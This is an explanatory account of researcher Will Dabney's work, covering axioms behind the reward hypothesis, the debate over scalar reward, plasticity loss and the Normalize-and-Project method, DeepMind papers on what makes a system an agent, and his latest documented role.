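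A cautious goal can violate independence. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by their worst outcome, so it prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 0 or 10. Now suppose it gets the lottery it chose only if a fair coin lands heads, and gets 0 otherwise. The worst outcome of both options is now 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though the coin toss changed both in the same way. Expected utility can't produce this pattern, because the coin toss halves the difference in expected utility between the options but doesn't remove it.

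The fifth axiom is new. For an experience t followed by a future A or B, it amounts to

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The button task breaks this rule. After pressing red in the kitchen the robot should prefer blue in the workshop, and after pressing blue it should prefer red. One of the two factors would have to be negative.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that, for every experience t and later history h,

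u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The theorem's equation follows from the axioms if the utility of an empty history is zero and r(t) is the utility of t alone. When B is the empty history, the fifth axiom becomes u(t, A) − r(t) = γ(t)u(A). Without the fifth axiom, a designer can still define the reward as the change in utility at each step, but calculating it may require the agent's entire history. Unlike the discount in most algorithms, γ(t) follows from the preferences and can vary from one experience to another.

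Sutton's hypothesis is therefore true only of goals that satisfy the axioms. The 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning* likewise concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

It can be hard to tell which axiom a goal breaks. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its goal penalizes variance in the total. Suppose the score is the mean total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which scores 1, but the agent has to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the time axiom and propose adding the memory to the state. But the goal also breaks the independence axiom, and memory can't fix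 that. A certain total of 1 scores higher than a certain total of 0. Independence requires the same ranking after each is mixed equally with a certain 0, but the first mixture scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and the second scores 0.

### The dispute over a single number

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that maximizing reward is enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. Singh and Precup's 2021 paper with Abel and Dabney left this claim for later work.

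Silver and his co-authors wrote that a scalar reward can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods with several rewards solve only specialised cases. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), arguing that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) disputed the broader claim that reward maximisation can explain abilities such as perception, language and imitation.

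Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when a designer has several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. For example, a single reward can't express the goal of maximizing the worst-performing objective, except in trivial cases.

They also proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce a return that equals a curved function of the original return across all possible trajectories. Economists use such curves to model caution. If an agent values the square root of its total, payments of 4 and 5 are worth √9 = 3. Adding the square roots of the two payments gives about 4.24, and the correct reward for the second payment depends on the first. This contradicts Silver and his co-authors' claim about risk, at least for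 Markov rewards in environments the designer doesn't know in advance.

A third result concerns tasks such as always staying able to return to the start. The agent doesn't have to go back, so its path doesn't show whether it has obeyed. For any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and write a suitable reward, but no single ordinary reward expresses the task in every environment.

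These results use a demanding definition of success, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. A Markov reward can always meet the weaker goal of making one particular deterministic policy optimal. Skalse and Abate argue that this isn't enough in practice, because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters.

### Relaxing the axioms

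In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) dropped one of the axioms, continuity, and obtained a list of rewards in order of priority instead of a single reward. A later reward matters only if the earlier ones tie. In their "safety first" case, a plan with a 99.9% chance of staying safe and a reward of 1 beats a plan with a 99.8% chance and a reward of 1,000. There is still a policy that is optimal from every starting state and never chooses actions at random, which isn't guaranteed when the designer instead limits average risk. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest using such priorities to keep an AI system inside a restricted environment, but accept that strict priorities suit only goals that nobody would trade off.

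A designer can also express the button task with several rewards, by counting red and blue presses separately and accepting only policies that score on both. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura proved that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it.

Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement on human values. Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that anyone who encodes a goal as a reward has to treat all the values involved in that goal as comparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes a method that lets people say two options are incomparable and learns several rewards from their answers.

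*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) provides alternative axioms to the time axiom for preferences that depend on the past. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, which Abel co-wrote, shows that the time axiom is equivalent to the paper's own condition on discounting when the other four axioms hold.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Abel and Ho list constrained, risk-sensitive and prioritised goals as more expressive than Markov reward. Distributional reinforcement learning is not on that list, because an agent that learns the whole distribution but acts on its mean has the same preferences as one that learns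 only the mean. They leave open which axioms goals in general should satisfy.

### When a reward exists but is hard to find

None of these theorems guarantees that people can write down the right reward, or that an agent will learn to pursue it. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside how rewards affect learning. They cite Littman's remark that it is hard to assign a meaningful penalty to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing a reward from preferences, but it requires consistent answers about the exact odds at which one outcome becomes as good as another.

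Developers often fit a reward to people's choices between examples of behaviour instead of writing one by hand. Skalse and Abate warn that most of these methods assume a single Markov reward, so they use the wrong model whenever no such reward can express people's preferences.

The fitted reward can be wrong even when a correct one exists. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses people who compare two moves from the same state by how good the future looks after each. With unlimited data, the differences between the fitted rewards equal the differences between the states' values. In the corridor from the start of this account, only reaching the dock earns a reward, but the three squares have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. The fitted reward would therefore be higher the closer the robot stands to the dock, as if being near it were a goal in itself.

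## Networks that keep learning, the Agency team and his latest role

Even with the right reward, an agent has to stay able to learn from it. After long training, neural networks often fit new targets more slowly or less well than a new network would, a problem researchers call plasticity loss. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it had already learned.

Reinforcement learning causes plasticity loss because the targets keep changing as the agent improves, a difficulty Dabney had already described in his dissertation. In the corridor with the charging dock, for example, the middle square's target rises from 0 to 9 as the robot learns, whereas a photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" throughout training.

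Dabney worked on the problem with Clare Lyle, who was first author of four papers on which he was last author. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) found that networks trained on a sequence of targets become slower to update their predictions. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023) linked the decline to a sharper loss surface, on which an ordinary training step can overshoot. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) separated several mechanisms, including drift in the signals that enter each unit and growth in the weights. The fourth paper, also from 2024, focused on weight growth.

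Dabney also contributed to 2023 work on "plasticity injection", which Evgenii Nikishin led. The method freezes a network's final layer, adds the output of a new layer and subtracts the output of a frozen copy of that new layer. The new layer and its copy cancel out at first, so the agent's predictions don't change, but the agent now has fresh weights to learn with.

### How growing weights shrink each step

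A unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Many networks also use layer normalisation, which rescales the totals in a layer to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Doubling every weight in the layer doubles every total, but the normalisation cancels the change. The output therefore depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length, or norm.

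Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, analysed what this does to learning. Suppose a layer has weights (1, 0), the step size is 0.1 and the negative gradient is (0, 1), so the update gives (1, 0.1). Doubling the original weights to (2, 0) leaves the output unchanged, but altering the second weight then turns the vector only half as far, so the negative gradient shrinks to (0, 0.5). The update gives (2, 0.05), which points in the same direction as (1, 0.025). The layer has changed a quarter as much as before, because doubling the norm halved both the size of the update and the effect of an update of a given size.

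For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is thus η/‖θ‖², where η is the nominal step size and ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights. Optimisers such as Adam, which is common in deep reinforcement learning, largely cancel differences in gradient size, so only one of the two halvings remains and the effective rate is η/‖θ‖.

The norm also tends to grow on its own. Lengthening the weight vector doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is always at right angles to the vector, and a step at right angles makes the vector longer. If every step had length 0.1, the squared norm would rise by 0.01 per step, and a vector of length 1 would reach length 2 after 300 steps. The squared norm grows linearly in this idealised case, though an appendix to the 2024 paper incorrectly gives linear growth for the norm itself.

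Dabney's dissertation and the 2012 step-size bound also dealt with how far an update really moves a prediction. The 2024 paper cites neither.

### Normalize-and-Project

As a remedy, Lyle, Dabney and their co-authors proposed Normalize-and-Project (NaP). The designer inserts a normalisation layer before every nonlinear function, and the training program periodically rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm. In the example above, (2, 0.05) becomes (1, 0.025). The output stays the same, but the next update has its full effect. In an Atari agent, rescaling after every 1,000 steps gave nearly the same results as rescaling after every step.

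The normalisation layers can also revive "dead" units, whose totals are always negative, so that their ReLU outputs only zeros and their weights receive no gradient. In a layer with totals of 3 and −4, normalisation divides both by the length of the vector, 5, so the first unit outputs 0.6 and the second outputs 0. If the second total rises to −3, the length falls to about 4.24 and the first unit's output rises to 0.71. The dead unit therefore affects the output through its neighbour, and its weights receive a small gradient. Adam can turn that gradient into a step of ordinary size, which may be enough to reactivate the unit. This works only if the normalisation comes before the ReLU.

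Lyle and colleagues first tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They gave the images random labels, trained a network to memorise them, then drew new labels, repeating this 500 times. Without normalisation, the network's gradients became unstably large, while with normalisation alone they shrank as the weights grew. Both networks got worse at later tasks, but a normalised network whose weights the researchers rescaled after each task kept performing like a new one.

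They then compared about seven existing remedies over 200 changes of labels. These included resetting inactive units, adding noise and pulling the weights back towards their initial values. The remedies' results differed widely when used alone, but adding NaP improved nearly all of them and removed most of the differences between them. This suggests that NaP deals with the main cause of failure in this test, though random labels are an artificial problem.

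NaP did little harm on ordinary tasks with a fixed dataset. The figures below are percentages of correct answers or, for the language tests, of correctly predicted tokens. The language model had 400 million parameters.

| Test | NaP | Normalisation only | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 94.64 | 94.47 | 94.65 |
| ImageNet (images) | 77.26 | 77.45 | 77.08 |
| C4 (web text) | 45.7 | 44.9 | 44.8 |
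| WikiText (encyclopedia text) | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.2 |
| Lambada (stories) | 56.6 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.8 | 67.1 | 67.3 |

The Atari results were more surprising. When Lyle and colleagues added NaP to Rainbow and kept the learning rate constant, the agent did worse in many games than it did with freely growing weights. The growing weights had gradually reduced the effective learning rate, and the agent needed those smaller steps to learn finer details of the values.

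Lyle and colleagues therefore set an explicit schedule, lowering the learning rate linearly from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ over the first half of training. (The appendix gives a starting rate ten times higher, but it also equates the decline with a 60-fold growth in the norm, which fits the lower figure.) With this schedule, NaP outperformed both standard Rainbow and Rainbow with normalisation alone across 57 games. A constant effective step is therefore not always best, and designers using NaP still have to choose a schedule.

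In the hardest test, one agent played ten games in turn for 20 million frames each, then went through all ten again. On the second round, the NaP agent learned each game about as well as a new network, while standard Rainbow did poorly on all of them. However, the researchers reset the optimiser and restarted the learning-rate schedule at every change of game, and an agent outside the laboratory may get no signal that its task has changed.

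### Later tests of the remedy

Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, call NaP a "competent plasticity-preserving baseline" but point out that it doesn't control how much a layer's weight matrix stretches signals in each direction. It fixes only the average of the squared stretches. A matrix that stretches two directions by 1 and 1 has the same norm as one that stretches them by 1.41 and 0.1, because both sets of squares add up to about 2. NaP would leave the second matrix unchanged, although that matrix almost erases signals in one direction.

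Their optimiser, AdamO, penalises every stretch that differs from 1. In one test, agents cycled 20 times through four simplified Atari games, for a total of 1.2 billion steps, and AdamO kept its performance throughout. It matched or beat NaP and the other methods in the group's tests. Unlike NaP, it also works in networks without normalisation layers, and it uses only a few percent more time and memory. Rosseau and colleagues were testing their own method, but their explanation of NaP's limit doesn't depend on the scores.

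Lyle later modified NaP in work without Dabney. A network that can still fit new data may generalise badly because it keeps relying on features it learned from old data. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, compare this problem with grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. They trained a small network on addition in which totals wrap around at 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs, which it typically memorised within about 1,000 steps. Raising the effective learning rate again could make the network learn the general rule at any point in training. The increase has to be temporary, because large steps prevent fine adjustments.

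Large weights don't always reduce plasticity. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations, increased a network's weights by 10 to 100 times on several sets of tasks without any loss of plasticity. NaP has become a standard method for comparison. In *Plasticine*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) include it among more than 13 remedies in a free toolkit for research on plasticity loss.

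### What makes a system an agent

In 2025, Dabney contributed to two papers, led by Abel, on what agents are. Both have the same 16 authors, in roughly alphabetical order apart from those listed first, so Dabney's position does not indicate his share of the work.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent can only be judged relative to a frame of reference. It uses four conditions for agency, based largely on a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argues that each depends on a choice the system itself doesn't determine.

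The system must first be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network or only its last layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of the environment. Moving the boundary can change which policy is optimal.

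An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, unlike a wall hit by a wrecking ball. In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues developed a method for finding agents in a causal model, but the result depends on which variables the model includes.

The third condition is having a goal. A working thermostat seems to have one, but so does a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, if its goal is 20°. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero everywhere, since every action is then equally good. An observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

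Finally, the system must adapt its behaviour to what it experiences. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but its rule for doing so stays the same, so it meets this condition only if any change in output counts as adapting.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work. Their examples make a good case that some choice of frame is necessary, but a weaker case that the choice is arbitrary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent when that helps predict its behaviour, and such a rule could favour one frame over another. Abel and colleagues raise this possibility but don't settle it.

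In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond cite 2025 work by Abel and colleagues among recent attempts to define individual agents, and note that none formally covers groups. Their own definition has the same problem with goals. Any part of a system counts as rational if its goal is a constant, because nothing it does can affect how well it meets that goal. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances.

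Their main example, the actor-critic algorithm, also shows how much the boundary matters. The critic learns to predict reward accurately, and the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither maximizes the actual reward, but together they can behave like a single agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues want to detect such combinations because a group of AI systems might acquire goals that none of its members has.

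### Plasticity and empowerment

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Their unit is the bit, the information in one fair coin toss. For a run in which the agent acts first, its plasticity in a particular environment is

Σᵢ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

where O stands for observations and A for actions. Each term is the amount by which knowing the earlier observations reduces uncertainty about the next action, for someone who already knows the earlier actions. When the environment could be any of several, plasticity is the highest value among them.

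Suppose the environment shows the agent the result of a fair coin flip at each step, and the agent presses one of two buttons. An agent that always presses the button matching the last flip has nine bits of plasticity over ten steps, because it makes its first press before seeing a flip. An agent that always presses the same button or presses at random has none.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures influence in the other direction, from actions to later observations. The agent receives observations and produces actions, while the environment receives actions and produces observations. It follows almost directly from the definitions that the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for example, each player is the other's environment, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

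The second result is a limit on an agent's combined plasticity and empowerment. Over a whole run, the two add up to the information that the agent's actions and observations share. That sum can't exceed the information in either sequence alone, which is at most ten bits for ten steps with two buttons and two possible observations. If the agent presses buttons at random and the environment displays each press, the agent has ten bits of empowerment, so its plasticity must be zero. Abel and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for any two stretches of time, using a new measure of information flow that can relate, for instance, the first hour's observations to the second hour's actions.

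The conflict applies only when both quantities cover the same stretches of time, so an agent could be highly plastic in one period and highly empowered in the next. Even over the same period, an agent with two bits of each out of a possible ten could increase both.

Agent plasticity differs from the ability to learn that networks lose in Lyle's experiments. A trained network that can no longer learn still has agent plasticity if it responds to what it observes. In a deterministic environment, an agent's past actions fix everything it will see, so a robot learning its way along a corridor with no chance events has zero agent plasticity, however much it learns. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest instead measuring how much observations influence the agent's memory or policy, which would bring the measure closer to learning.

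They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. A thermostat in a draughty room would qualify, because it responds to the temperature and changes it. But applying the definition still requires choosing a boundary between the agent and its environment.

### Latest documented role

On 29 December 2025, Abel's homepage listed him as "on the Agency team led by Will Dabney" at DeepMind. This is the latest dated statement of Dabney's role. An undated first-person biography, found in a copy rather than on a page confirmed to be Dabney's, gives his title as senior staff research scientist. The newest research it describes is the 2020 dopamine study, so the title may be several years old.

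As of January 2026, the online bibliography *Will Dabney* listed at least 61 papers by him from 2017 to 2025. The newest, from October 2025, is about agents that learn how to learn when they can see only part of their situation.

Google DeepMind's leadership and research staff changed considerably in 2026. David Silver, who had worked with Dabney on Rainbow, left in February, according to The Decoder. It also reported that Demis Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive and Jeff Dean as chief scientist. Fortune (2026) described a series of departures among the company's researchers. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini and frontier AI research. No announcement about Dabney is known, so it is unconfirmed whether he still leads the team or whether it still exists in the same form.

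### Published views on AI

The same undated biography contains the only clear statement of Dabney's own expectations. It describes his research agenda as finding the critical path to human-level AI and says that the most significant breakthrough in human history is "only a handful of great papers away". It doesn't give a date, specify which papers are missing, or say whether the breakthrough would be dangerous.

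There is no known interview, talk, signed statement or post by Dabney about AI safety, risk or governance, although a signature on a long open letter would be easy to miss. His joint papers touch on these subjects only briefly. The 2024 paper on learning rates includes a note that its seven authors expect no broader social impact from their findings. The paper on plasticity and empowerment mentions that other researchers have used empowerment to study safety and alignment. Neither passage shows what Dabney himself thinks about the risks of AI.
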